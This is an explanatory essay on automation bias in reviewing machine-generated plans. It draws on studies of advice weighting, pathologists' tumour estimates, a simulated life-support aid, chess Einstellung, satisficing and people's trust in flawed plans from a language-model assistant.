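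The second experiment, with 479 people, added the missing comparison, a group that judged 40 students without any AI and had 25 seconds for each. For students the AI got wrong with low confidence, this group was right 61.8% of the time. Another group also had 25 seconds for each of these students but could see the AI's wrong prediction, and it was right only 37.5% of the time. Both groups had the same time to think, so the gap of 24 percentage points comes from seeing the prediction. This is stronger evidence for an effect of plan-first presentation than the first experiment provided, although the gap again includes the effect of any trust that the false figure of 85% created.

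The second experiment also gives little reason to think that more time is the remedy. In the same cases, people who had about 18 seconds for every student were right 36.4% of the time, only slightly less often than people who had 25 seconds, who were right 37.5% of the time. The first experiment may have made time look more useful than it is. Its reversed predictions contradicted facts that had led the AI to the right answer, so a person who kept reading was likely to notice the conflict.

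People did somewhat better, at 43.8%, when they had 25 seconds and also saw that the AI's confidence was low. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the time from that of the confidence information. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, between 61% and 62%, because the AI's correct predictions helped the people who saw them about as much as its wrong ones hurt them.

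### The weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If the ward manager first thinks she needs 40 extra hours, the program advises 70, and she settles on 55, the weight is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 0.5, because she moved half the distance. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If she had moved away from the advice, to 25 hours, the weight would be −0.5.

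A weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway to the program's estimate, can be exactly right. Suppose the manager's estimates and the program's both typically miss by 10 hours, and their errors are independent. The errors then partly cancel, so the average of the two estimates typically misses by about 7 hours, and no other weight does better. When errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is the square of the person's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both errors. If the program typically misses by only 5 hours, the best weight is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8, and a manager who moves halfway has trusted it too little. If the program typically misses by 20, the best weight is 0.2, and moving halfway is too much. A weight of advice is therefore evidence of bias only when the accuracy of both the person and the program is known.

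People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward the advice they receive. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the average weight on advice was about 0.3. People seem to give computer advice more weight, with averages of about 0.45 in one study of algorithmic advice and 0.54 in another, where general practitioners used AI to assess cancer risk.

The measure is also undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and erratic when the two are close. If the manager starts at 40 hours, receives advice of 42 and ends at 45, her weight is 2.5, although she moved only five hours. Many researchers reduce values above 1 to 1, which can hide how far people moved past the advice.

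The weight-of-advice formula also needs an initial estimate, which is a more serious problem for studying plan-first presentation. A manager who sees the program's 70 before forming a view has no initial estimate. If a researcher asks her for one first, the presentation becomes own-judgment-first, and she may defend the figure she has just given. Most published weights of advice therefore describe people who had already committed to an answer, as does Goddard's range of 6 to 11%.

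Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing groups, which doesn't require anyone to give an initial estimate. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) proposed an index that divides the difference between two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors. For the wheel of fortune, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. The index describes a group, so it cannot show which people the anchor influenced. Researchers can also collect each person's unaided estimate long before the machine's proposal appears.

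### Pathologists and tumour cells

Rosbach and colleagues used this second solution. Their pathology experts judged every image patch without the AI, then saw the AI's estimate for it two weeks later. Half of the patches in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a working image-recognition program, so its mistakes were real, and it made large errors on about half of the patches.

Rosbach and colleagues then calculated how well the expert's own earlier figure and the AI's figure predicted the final estimate. The AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the expert's, with a weight of 0.44 compared with 0.55. Under the countdown, the weights were almost equal, at 0.48 for the AI and 0.50 for the expert.

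These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. Even if an expert ignored the AI completely, its prediction would help to predict her second reading of an image, because both tend to fall near the true value. If her first reading and the AI's prediction were about equally accurate and their errors were independent, this calculation could give each a weight close to 0.5. Real experts probably repeat some of their own errors, which would raise the weight on their first reading, but measuring by how much would require a group that did the task twice without AI.

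The experts clearly made some use of the AI. Without a countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the AI, and looking at the same images again would probably not have helped that much.

The same difficulty affects the finding that experts gave good advice more weight than bad. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first figure, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts may often have been able to tell when the AI was wrong. But the AI also tends to be closer to the truth when an expert's first reading was unusually poor, and a second reading would then tend to move back towards the truth, and so towards the AI, even without advice. Rosbach and colleagues take the weight of 0.30 as a sign that experts could not fully disregard poor advice. They may be right, but ordinary variation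 between readings could also explain part of that weight.

The 7% of cases in which an expert gave up a correct assessment for a wrong one were 38 of 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires. In another 29 cases, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. The AI therefore caused slightly more threshold errors than it corrected, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average.

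Because of the threshold, an ordinary compromise can also count as automation bias. Suppose that 30% of the cells are tumour cells, an expert estimates 28%, which counts as correct, and the AI estimates 18%. If she moves halfway towards the AI's figure, her estimate becomes 23%, which counts as wrong. Averaging two opinions is usually a good policy, and she did not accept the AI's output blindly, but the case is still classed as automation bias because she gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

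### From a number to a plan with many steps

Calculating a weight of advice for plans requires a way to measure how far apart two plans are. A person can move part of the way from an estimate of 40 to one of 70, but two plans often have no midpoint. For example, a pilot who averaged a route north of a storm with a route south of it would fly into the storm.

One way to measure the distance between two plans is to count the shifts they fill differently. Suppose the ward manager has four shifts to fill, and her own plan and the program's plan name different people for all four. If her final plan follows the program on two of them, she has moved halfway. However, this count treats every shift as equally important, and the choice of a senior nurse for Sunday night may matter more than the other three together. The shifts also depend on one another. A nurse who works on Saturday night cannot work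 on Sunday morning, so a single change of mind can count as three differences.

A researcher could instead measure the distance between plans by their results, such as fuel, cost or waiting time, but two very different plans can have the same results. Layton and colleagues grouped routes by general direction, which captures a difference that pilots care about but doesn't count smaller changes. A pilot who takes the computer's northern route and moves it 50 miles away from the storm stays in the same class, although he may have removed the danger.

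These definitions can give different results for the same person. If the manager still borrows two nurses from the surgical ward but replaces both names, a measure based on names would show a complete change, while one based on the approach would show none. People who edit a machine's plan may well change the details freely but keep the basic approach. Anchoring would then show up mainly in the approach, and an experimenter who counted edits would miss it.

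The three accounts of anchoring do not apply equally well to plans. Effortful adjustment needs a series of steps leading away from the anchor, and it is not obvious what those steps would be for a plan. In Case 3 of the flight-planning experiment, pilots who doubted the computer's eastern route drew a separate western route and chose between the two, rather than shifting the eastern route little by little. Selective accessibility needs no scale, since a plan can bring to mind the facts that support it just as a number can. This account would explain why pilots in Case 1 looked at the weather but did not use it against the computer's route. However, it is hard to test with records of what people looked at, because the bias would lie in what they remembered.

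Tversky and Kahneman connected anchoring with planning, though not with machines. A plan works only if every step works, so a plan with seven steps that each have a 90% chance of success has only a 48% chance overall. They describe an experiment by Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred betting on seven successes in a row at these odds to betting on a single event with a 50% chance. They attribute this to people starting from the 90% and adjusting too little for the number of successes needed. A reviewer who finds each step of a machine's plan likely to work could overrate the whole plan in the same way. But someone who wrote the plan herself could make the same error, so it does not explain why seeing the machine's plan *first* would make a difference.

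Tversky and Kahneman's work on forecasts is closer to what happened to the pilots. When people give a range that they are almost certain contains the true value, they tend to start from their best estimate and stretch the range too little. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. A plan based on a single forecast gives the pilot a best estimate to start from. A pilot who starts from a storm's forecast position may imagine it straying by a few miles when it could stray by fifty. This fits what the pilots in Cases 1 and 3 failed to consider, but nobody measured how far they thought the storms might move.

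There is little direct evidence on how people edit machine drafts. The writing-assistant study that Bengio and colleagues cite is consistent with people anchoring on a text. Participants in the large experiment by Beck and colleagues did work closer to a reviewer's. They checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The experimenters had prepared the suggestions themselves and varied whether the first three were right, whether people who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accuracy earned a bonus.

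People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, while the bonus made no consistent difference. The best predictor of performance was each person's attitude to AI, which Beck and colleagues had measured a week or more earlier. Sceptics caught more errors, and people favourable to automation accepted more of them. This is hard to explain by anchoring alone. A number from a wheel of fortune shifts people's estimates even though they have no reason to trust it, so if anchoring were the main cause, their opinion of the source should matter less than it did.

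All eight versions of the task included AI suggestions, so Beck and colleagues could not compare their participants with people who extracted the figures unaided. Each suggestion was a single value to accept or replace, with no structure a reviewer could keep while changing the details. To test for anchoring on a plan, an experimenter would have to give different groups different but equally good machine plans, let them edit freely, and see whether the groups' final plans still differed in approach. The flight-planning experiment did not allow this comparison, because every pilot in the automatic group saw the same route.

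## Do people stop looking for information and alternatives?

A person who sees a machine's plan first may stop looking too soon. The ward manager could stop looking for data that would test the program's plan, such as the surgical ward's admissions list, for other plans, such as hiring an agency nurse, or both. Neither search guarantees a good decision, since some pilots in Case 3 of the flight-planning experiment searched widely and still took the computer's poor route.

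Researchers can observe people's search for information more easily than their search for alternatives. A computer can hide each piece of information until someone requests it and record every request, but a person may think of another plan and drop it without leaving a trace.

### Recording which data people open

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally ran by itself, but valves could leak or jam and sensors could fail. When an alarm came on, the student had to work out the cause and order the right repair. Fourteen students did this unaided. The other 42 saw an automated aid's diagnosis as soon as the alarm came on. This is plan-first presentation, although the aid proposed a cause and did not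 always propose a plan. Because the aid was simulated, the experimenters could decide when it would be wrong.

Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. Manzey and colleagues had worked out which readings a person needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis. Checking a simple fault took two readings, and checking a harder one took three or four. The hardest took two readings and two test actions, because two diagnoses could otherwise fit. The computer logged each click, so the experimenters could calculate what share of the necessary steps a student had completed before ordering the repair.

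The students had trained for a day and passed a test on the faults. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check every diagnosis. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

While the aid was right, students completed 93.5% of the necessary steps on average. They gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues consider a sensible way to save effort. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it, while only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. This difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02) is fairly good evidence that seeing the aid's diagnosis led people into the error.

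The type of aid made little difference. Six of 14 students made the error when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven of 14 when it also listed what to do, and five of 14 when it offered to carry out the repair as well. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference, but these results don't suggest that a complete plan misleads people more than a diagnosis alone.

If early stopping caused these errors, the 18 students who made them should have skipped some of the data. Seven did, but the other 11 opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

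The 93.5% figure compares students who had the aid with an ideal checker. Manzey and colleagues did not calculate the score for the unaided group, so it cannot show whether students with the aid stopped looking for information earlier than they would have without it. Those students ordered repairs faster than the unaided group, but confirming a diagnosis takes less time than finding one.

### Opening the data without taking it in

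The 11 students who opened everything could have gone wrong in two ways. They may have noticed that the readings contradicted the aid, but given that evidence too little weight and trusted the aid anyway. Or they may have looked at the readings without taking in the contradiction, so they never really had the evidence to weigh.

According to the log, students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the students who missed it had not taken the readings in. But the first group may have slowed down because they had noticed the contradiction, since people tend to look again at a surprising number. The times therefore show that the other students didn't react to the contradiction, without establishing the reason.

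A second experiment therefore tested what people had seen. Another 88 students worked with the aid that could carry out repairs. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. Students then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened and how the critical readings related to each other.

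Eleven students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary data. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

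Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on this experiment. It is like a driver checking the mirror and still pulling out in front of a motorcycle. Similarly, the ward manager could open the email about the heavy Saturday without taking it in, and truthfully say that she had checked her messages.

The recall test has its own weakness, because students took it after making their decision. The wrong diagnosis would have led them to expect a normal nitrogen flow. The three students may have paid too little attention to the reading, or read it properly and later remembered a value that fitted their decision. They may also have seen what they expected to see, which would be closer to the selective thinking that some psychologists use to explain anchoring. Five people are too few to tell which explanation is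 right.

Even so, incomplete searches cannot explain all the errors in the two experiments. Of the 29 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 16 had opened all the data they needed. A safeguard that only made people open every file would not have helped those 16, and some of the other 13 might still have gone wrong after a complete check.

### When people do skip the checks

Early stopping mattered much more in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which used an earlier version of the same simulation with 24 students, one of whom was excluded. The students opened only 60% of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed a wrong diagnosis. About four in five of those who followed it had not opened all the necessary data.

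While the aid was still right, students who later caught its error had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. This is the clearest link between skipped data and commission errors in these experiments, but it is only a correlation. The students who checked more readings may also have understood the system better.

The 60% covers all relevant readings, including some that were useful but not essential, so it is not directly comparable with the 93.5% in the later experiment. But we can compare the share of errors that followed a complete check, which was about a fifth in this experiment, 11 out of 18 in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and five out of 11 in the second. Cutting the search short therefore seems to be a major cause of error in some groups and a minor one in others, even with nearly the same task and the same kind of participant.

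### Why attention might drift away from a reliable machine

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed that automation bias depends largely on attention. People can't attend closely to everything, so they attend less to whatever a machine seems to be handling well. Sometimes they stop opening the data, and sometimes they open it out of habit while thinking about something else. This account explains both the students who skipped readings and those who looked at them without taking them in.

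According to the review, people monitor a machine poorly when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the machine for attention. Students in the simulation were in that position: while dealing with a fault, they also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute. But Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task, so competing work cannot be the whole explanation. A ward manager looking at a single plan may have nothing else to distract her.

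Reichenbach and colleagues suggested how the habit might develop. Each correct diagnosis raises a person's trust, so she checks a little less, and when nothing goes wrong, she checks even less the next time. If so, people should be more likely to make the error after a long run of correct diagnoses. The second experiment tested this by having the aid give either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Six of 44 students made the error after the short run and five of 44 after the long one, so there was no sign of an increase. But the long run lasted only about two hours, and people in real jobs may work with a system for years.

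### Letting people see the machine fail

In the same experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and these students went on to check more thoroughly than the others. Among students who completed all four half-hour blocks, those who saw the early error opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the rest. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it gave correct diagnoses, but they didn't start checking less.

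Of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail, two followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. Manzey and colleagues report a p-value below 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.05, so the evidence is promising but not strong.

In 2008, Bahner, Hueper and Manzey let some people see a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses during training, and told others only that it could fail. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants later followed a wrong diagnosis, generally without having checked it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to skip checks. A warning was therefore less effective than experience at getting people to check, although both taught them that the aid could fail.

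People who have seen an aid fail may learn to check only for that kind of failure. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid twice failed to raise an alarm during training. Students who had experienced this looked at the system more often when no alarm was on, with about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of them missed it too, compared with 80% of the students who had only received a warning. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the other students did, and they followed the wrong diagnosis about as often. In an earlier study, people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

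A ward manager who once caught the scheduling program double-booking a nurse might check every later plan for double bookings but still not ask whether the surgical ward can spare anyone. Managers would probably need to see each important kind of failure before they would check for it. Showing them these failures requires knowing in advance how the program fails, which is harder with a general-purpose AI than with a simulated life-support aid.

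### Marked images and answers from a language model

A machine can also shorten a search by showing people where to look. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) studied this with a simulated version of the software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. Participants who were not radiologists searched for targets hidden in patterned noise instead of real scans. The software marked most targets but missed some. An eye tracker showed that people who had the marks looked at less of each image than people who didn't.

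In the first of two experiments, the marks helped people overall, but people missed unmarked targets more often than when the image had no marks. In the second, the marks gave more information about what an object was than about where to look. People again looked at less of the image, but they did not clearly miss more unmarked targets. Searching less is therefore a risk, and how much harm it does depends on what is in the part of the image people skip.

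Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to research products with either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on a large language model. Those using the language model finished faster and made fewer queries. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the tool's information was reliable, but they often accepted its mistakes.

People who make fewer queries may still gather as much information, because one answer from a language model can contain a comparison that would take several web searches. But they no longer make the comparison themselves. Someone who opens five web pages may notice that two of them disagree, while someone who reads a single summary won't have that chance unless she looks for a second source. In a further experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues used colour to highlight low-confidence information in the tool's answers, and people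 caught more of the mistakes. This suggests that many of them could recognise a mistake once their attention was drawn to it.

### How a first idea steers the search for other plans

The best evidence on whether people look for other plans comes from chess. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) examines the Einstellung effect, in which familiar features of a problem bring a solution to mind and that solution prevents the person from finding a better one. The effect occurs in experts working in their own field as well as in people facing unfamiliar problems.

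Bilalić and colleagues asked strong chess players to find the fastest checkmate on a board that offered two. One was the smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was quicker but less familiar. Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* recounts that players who had spotted the smothered mate seemed unable to notice the quicker one. When the experimenters used a nearly identical board, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players did find the quicker solution. They clearly had the skill to find it, so the familiar idea must have kept them from seeing it on the first board.

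*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), by Bilalić and colleagues, reports eye movements showing that the players' first idea drew their attention towards information that fitted it and away from information that did not. This continued even when the players believed they were looking for alternatives.

A first idea can keep people from finding alternatives even if they never decide to stop searching. Once a chess player has thought of the smothered mate, the squares it depends on seem important to her. When she looks for something better, she starts with those squares, and what she sees there reminds her of the first plan. The quicker mate depends on other squares, which she has no particular reason to look at. After a while she concludes that there is nothing better, although she has mostly examined the same solution several times.

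The ward manager could search in the same way. The program's plan would make the surgical ward's staff list seem important, so she would look there for alternatives and find a different pair of nurses. Nothing on that list would remind her that she could postpone two admissions instead. If someone asked her later, she would sincerely say she had considered other options.

Timing a search or asking people whether they looked for alternatives can mislead researchers. A player can spend several minutes looking and report a thorough search without having considered a different idea. Experimenters need to know which parts of the problem people examined, or how different their alternatives were. Layton and colleagues, for example, counted routes by general direction.

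However, a chess player's first idea comes from her own memory, while a machine's plan comes from outside. The plan may hold a person's attention less firmly if it doesn't match anything familiar, or more firmly because it stays on the screen while she thinks. The flight-planning experiment gave mixed results on this point. The automatic group explored fewer general directions than the sketchers in Case 1 but not in Case 3.

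The chess results also complicate the case for own-judgment-first presentation. Making her own plan first protects a manager from fixating on the machine's idea, but she can still become fixed on her own, as the chess players did. If her first idea is poor, a different proposal from the program might get her to look elsewhere.

### Is a shorter search simply efficient?

If the aid is nearly always right, a person who checks everything wastes a lot of time. Bilalić and colleagues similarly point out that the habit of following a first idea gives chess players a fast answer in familiar positions. On this view, the students who followed a wrong diagnosis used a sound method and were unlucky.

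The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues lets us estimate how often an aid must be right for students to do better with it than without it. When the aid was correct, students using it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the unaided group. When it was wrong, 57% of them diagnosed the fault correctly, compared with 93% of the unaided group. If the aid is right 90 times in 100, students with it would get about 96 faults right, and unaided students about 91. If it is right 80 times in 100, both groups would get about 91 right, and below that students would do better without it. This assumes that people would keep following wrong diagnoses at the same rate however often they met them, but the second experiment suggests that they would become more careful.

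Other tasks show the same trade-off. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), people looking for aircraft on conflicting paths were more accurate with an aid than without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. People can also interfere too much. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (2022), people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. So a longer search does not always improve decisions, especially if the person is likely to reject correct advice.

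Efficiency is a weak justification for the 11 students who opened every necessary reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis, because they had already spent the time that a check requires. If they were saving effort, they saved the few seconds of thought needed to make use of the readings.

Whether a check is worth the time also depends on how many bad plans it catches. Suppose the ward manager's program gets 90 weekends in 100 right, and that checking each plan for five minutes would catch eight of the ten bad ones. Checking all 100 plans would take her a little over eight hours, or about an hour for each bad weekend she prevents. Most hospitals would accept that. They might not if each check took an hour, or if checking caught only one of the ten bad plans.

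The students did not quite save their checks for the plans most likely to be wrong, as an efficient reviewer would. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults but only 91.1% for the hardest. Most of those whose aid could carry out the whole repair skipped the test actions that the hardest faults required. Skipping these actions saved the most effort because they took the most time, but they were the only way to decide between two diagnoses that fitted the same readings.

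## Do people accept the first plan that looks good enough?

A person may also stop searching because the plan in front of her seems good enough. The ward manager reads that two surgical nurses will cover the weekend, thinks "that will do", and turns to her next job. On this account, the better the plan looks, the sooner she stops searching. If the program had left Sunday night unstaffed, she would have seen that its plan was poor and started on one of her own.

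### Simon's rule

Economists traditionally assumed that people compare all their options and choose the best. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that anyone makes the calculations this requires in a complicated situation. He proposed a simpler procedure, which he later called satisficing. A person divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines the options one at a time, and takes the first satisfactory one. For example, someone selling her house might consider any offer above $15,000 satisfactory. If offers arrive one by one, she accepts the first above that price, without finding out whether a later buyer would have paid $25,000.

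Satisficing saves a lot of thinking. Simon tried a version of it on two chess positions where the next 16 moves could be played in about a septillion ways (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). He looked only for a clearly good move and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

Simon suggested that the acceptance threshold rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they don't. For example, a ward manager lowers her threshold if she normally insists on experience with her ward's infusion pumps but settles for two qualified people without it. A persistent person may instead keep the same threshold and look for more options.

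A satisficer's choice also depends on the order in which she sees her options. Simon had no theory of which move a chess player would examine first, but a house seller sees offers in the order they arrive. Plan-first presentation also fixes the order, by always showing the machine's plan first. If the machine's plan and the manager's own plan would both pass her threshold, she will use whichever she sees first. Own-judgment-first presentation would favour her own plan, which helps only if her plans are better than the machine's.

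### When is it worth making another plan?

A person who knew the odds could calculate the best threshold. Suppose weekend plans are worth anything from 0 to 100 points, with all values equally likely, and making another plan costs the manager 2 points' worth of time. If she already has a plan worth R, the chance that a new one will be better is (100 − R)/100. A better plan will improve on hers by (100 − R)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from one more attempt, and she should stop when this gain is no greater than the cost:

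(100 − R)² / 200 = 2, so R = 80

Another attempt would gain her 4.5 points on average if her plan is worth 70, which is more than the 2 points she loses by trying again, but only half a point if her plan is worth 90.

Now suppose the program's plan appears to be worth 82 points but is really worth 50. The manager expects another attempt to gain about 1.6 points, less than the 2 points deducted for making it, so she stops before making a plan of her own. If she had known the plan's real value, she would have kept making plans until one was worth at least 80. That would have taken five attempts on average, for a deduction of 10 points, and her final plan would have been worth 90 on average. She would have ended with an average of 80 points, 30 more than she gets by accepting the program's plan.

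The harm came from overestimating the plan by 32 points, not from her stopping rule. If the plan had been worth 82, she would have been right to take it, since further search would have left her with only 80 on average. A higher threshold would help only a little. If she raised it to 85, she would reject this plan and lose less than one point on average from the extra searching, but she would still accept a plan that seemed worth 90 and was actually worth 50.

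The threshold also depends on effort. If the manager is at the end of a double shift and the effort of another plan is equivalent to losing 8 points, the same equation gives a threshold of 60. She will now accept a plan worth 65 that she would have rejected that morning. A colleague might think her standards had slipped, even if she judges the plan's quality correctly. Satisficing therefore overlaps with saving effort. Theories of mental effort try to explain what makes another plan effortful, while the stopping rule describes how a person responds to that effort.

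The calculation assumes that each new plan is independent of the last. The chess players who kept returning to the smothered mate were not making independent attempts, so looking for another plan was worth less to them than the formula suggests.

### How students searched for the largest amount

It is hard to tell from a final choice alone whether someone satisficed. So in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin recorded how students' choices changed while they were still thinking. Students chose from 10, 20 or 40 options. Each was an amount of money, written in words as a series of three or seven additions and subtractions that they had to work out. In a first experiment, 22 students with no time limit missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds, and in 65% of rounds with 40 options of seven operations each.

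In the main experiment, 76 students had two minutes in which they could change their selection at any time. The computer then picked a random moment from those two minutes, and a student's pay depended on what she had selected at that moment, so she had reason to always keep the best option she had found so far selected.

Most students searched the way Simon described. When they switched, they usually switched to a larger amount, which suggests that they worked out one option at a time. They also tended to keep searching while the amount they held was below a certain threshold and to stop once it was above. This rule fitted about 86% of observations when the options were simple and about 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for stopping at random. Students who found a large amount early stopped quickly, so they weren't just searching for a fixed time.

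Caplin and colleagues estimated a threshold of $9.54 for ten simple options and $6.36 for ten complicated ones. With 40 options, the thresholds were $15.54 and $10.84. The lower thresholds for complicated options fit the stopping rule, in which the threshold falls when options take longer to evaluate. But the best threshold does not depend on the number of options, and the students' thresholds were higher when there were more options. They seem to have used a rule of thumb that worked reasonably well instead of the ideal rule.

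The position of an option also mattered. About half of the students searched from the top of the screen down, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure. People chose well among the items they had looked at, but they looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices. How they decided when to stop searching combined features of satisficing and ideal search.

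These results show that people often stop searching once an option meets a threshold, but they are only indirect evidence about machine plans. Caplin and colleagues started every round with an option worth $0 already selected, so no one had a reason to keep it. A person who sees a machine's plan first starts with an option that may look very good. The students could also calculate the exact value of any option, which the manager can't do for a staffing plan. The stopping rule did harm in her case only because she misjudged the plan.

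Records of what people look at allow a stricter test, because a satisficer should choose the last option she examined unless she has examined them all (Dean, 2017, *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*). In Case 1 of the flight-planning experiment, most pilots with a computer-generated route behaved this way. But in Case 3, four pilots in the automatic group kept the poor route, and at least three of them had displayed a different kind of route before going back to the first one. They may have lowered their thresholds when the other routes disappointed them, as Simon's theory allows, or used a different rule.

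### Dropping a rival on one criterion

Tversky (1972), in *Elimination by aspects*, proposed a rule that could explain why a person examines a second plan and still chooses the first. The person picks a feature they want and drops every option without it, then repeats this with other features until one option is left.

Suppose the ward manager compares the program's plan with hiring an agency nurse. She first asks which plan stays within her budget. The agency nurse would cost slightly too much, so she drops that option, which leaves only the program's plan. If she had first asked which plan was safe for the surgical ward on a heavy Saturday, she would have dropped the program's plan instead. Because she never weighs the two plans as wholes, she can reject one over a small overspend without considering a serious danger in the other.

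A machine's plan has an advantage under this rule because the program designed it to meet certain criteria. Pilots in Case 3 rejected the western route for its turbulence and kept the computer's route by default. The computer's route was certain to pass the same test because the program had already ruled out forecast turbulence. It could have failed only on something the program ignored, such as errors in the forecast. The more closely a reviewer's criteria match the program's, the less likely she is to find a reason to reject its plan.

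A satisficer who accepts the machine's plan never develops a rival, while someone who eliminates by aspects may develop several and reject each for a reason that sounds sensible. Showing the second person more alternatives would help little if they reject those in the same way.

### When the first idea is often the best

Some evidence also supports taking the first option. *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* (Klein, Wolf and colleagues, 1995) is a standard source for the view that skilled players tend to think of a good move first. Johnson and Raab (2003) similarly reported that handball players' first ideas for what to do next tended to be better than their later ones. If a person's best options come to mind first, a longer search mostly adds worse ones, and she may persuade herself to choose one.

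Whether people accept the first plan that looks good enough seems to depend on skill. Raab, Klenk and colleagues, in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, asked chess players for their intuitive move, then for other possible moves, and finally for their best one. Among lower-rated players, the first move was not clearly better than the later ones. Even so, intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones.

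The smothered-mate experiments are consistent with these findings, since a strong player's first idea can be good in most positions and still keep the player from seeing a better one in a few.

But the argument for first options does not apply to a machine's plan. A skilled nurse thinks of a certain colleague first because, in her experience, that colleague has coped well on similar weekends, so the fact that the idea came first is evidence that it is good. The program's plan comes first only because the screen's designer put it there, so its position is not evidence of its quality. The manager's own skill isn't evidence either, because she didn't come up with the plan.

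She may also lose a useful warning. When a weekend is unusual, she will probably be slow to think of a plan and unsure of it, which is a sign that she should look further. The program may present its plan just as quickly and neatly on an unusual weekend as on a routine one. Its plan can still be a good place to start. If the program is right more often than she is, its plan will on average be better than her own first idea, as the computer's routes were in Case 2.

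### Do people notice that a machine's plan is flawed?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people could judge plans from a digital assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm or booking a flight, and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The researchers divided 248 people, recruited online, into four groups. Two groups could edit the plan before the assistant started, and two had to use it as it was. Within each pair, one group could correct the assistant's actions as it worked.

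Three of the six plans were flawed. The clearest flaw was in a currency task, where the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one step, but the assistant could take only one action per step, so it left one out. No one who had to use this plan unchanged got a correct result.

After the planning stage, people said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, trust averaged 87% for flawed and correct plans alike. In one of these groups, 80% of people trusted even the currency plan, and in the other 89% did. If people had seen the flaws but had low standards, they should still have trusted the correct plans more. The equal figures are evidence that they misjudged the plans' quality, which is how the stopping rule did harm in the manager's case.

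A study by He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Depending on the task and the group, 75 to 97% of people trusted the correct plans, but only 3 to 27% distrusted the flawed ones. Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in every group, which is what someone who trusted every plan would score. Letting people edit the plan did not change this average.

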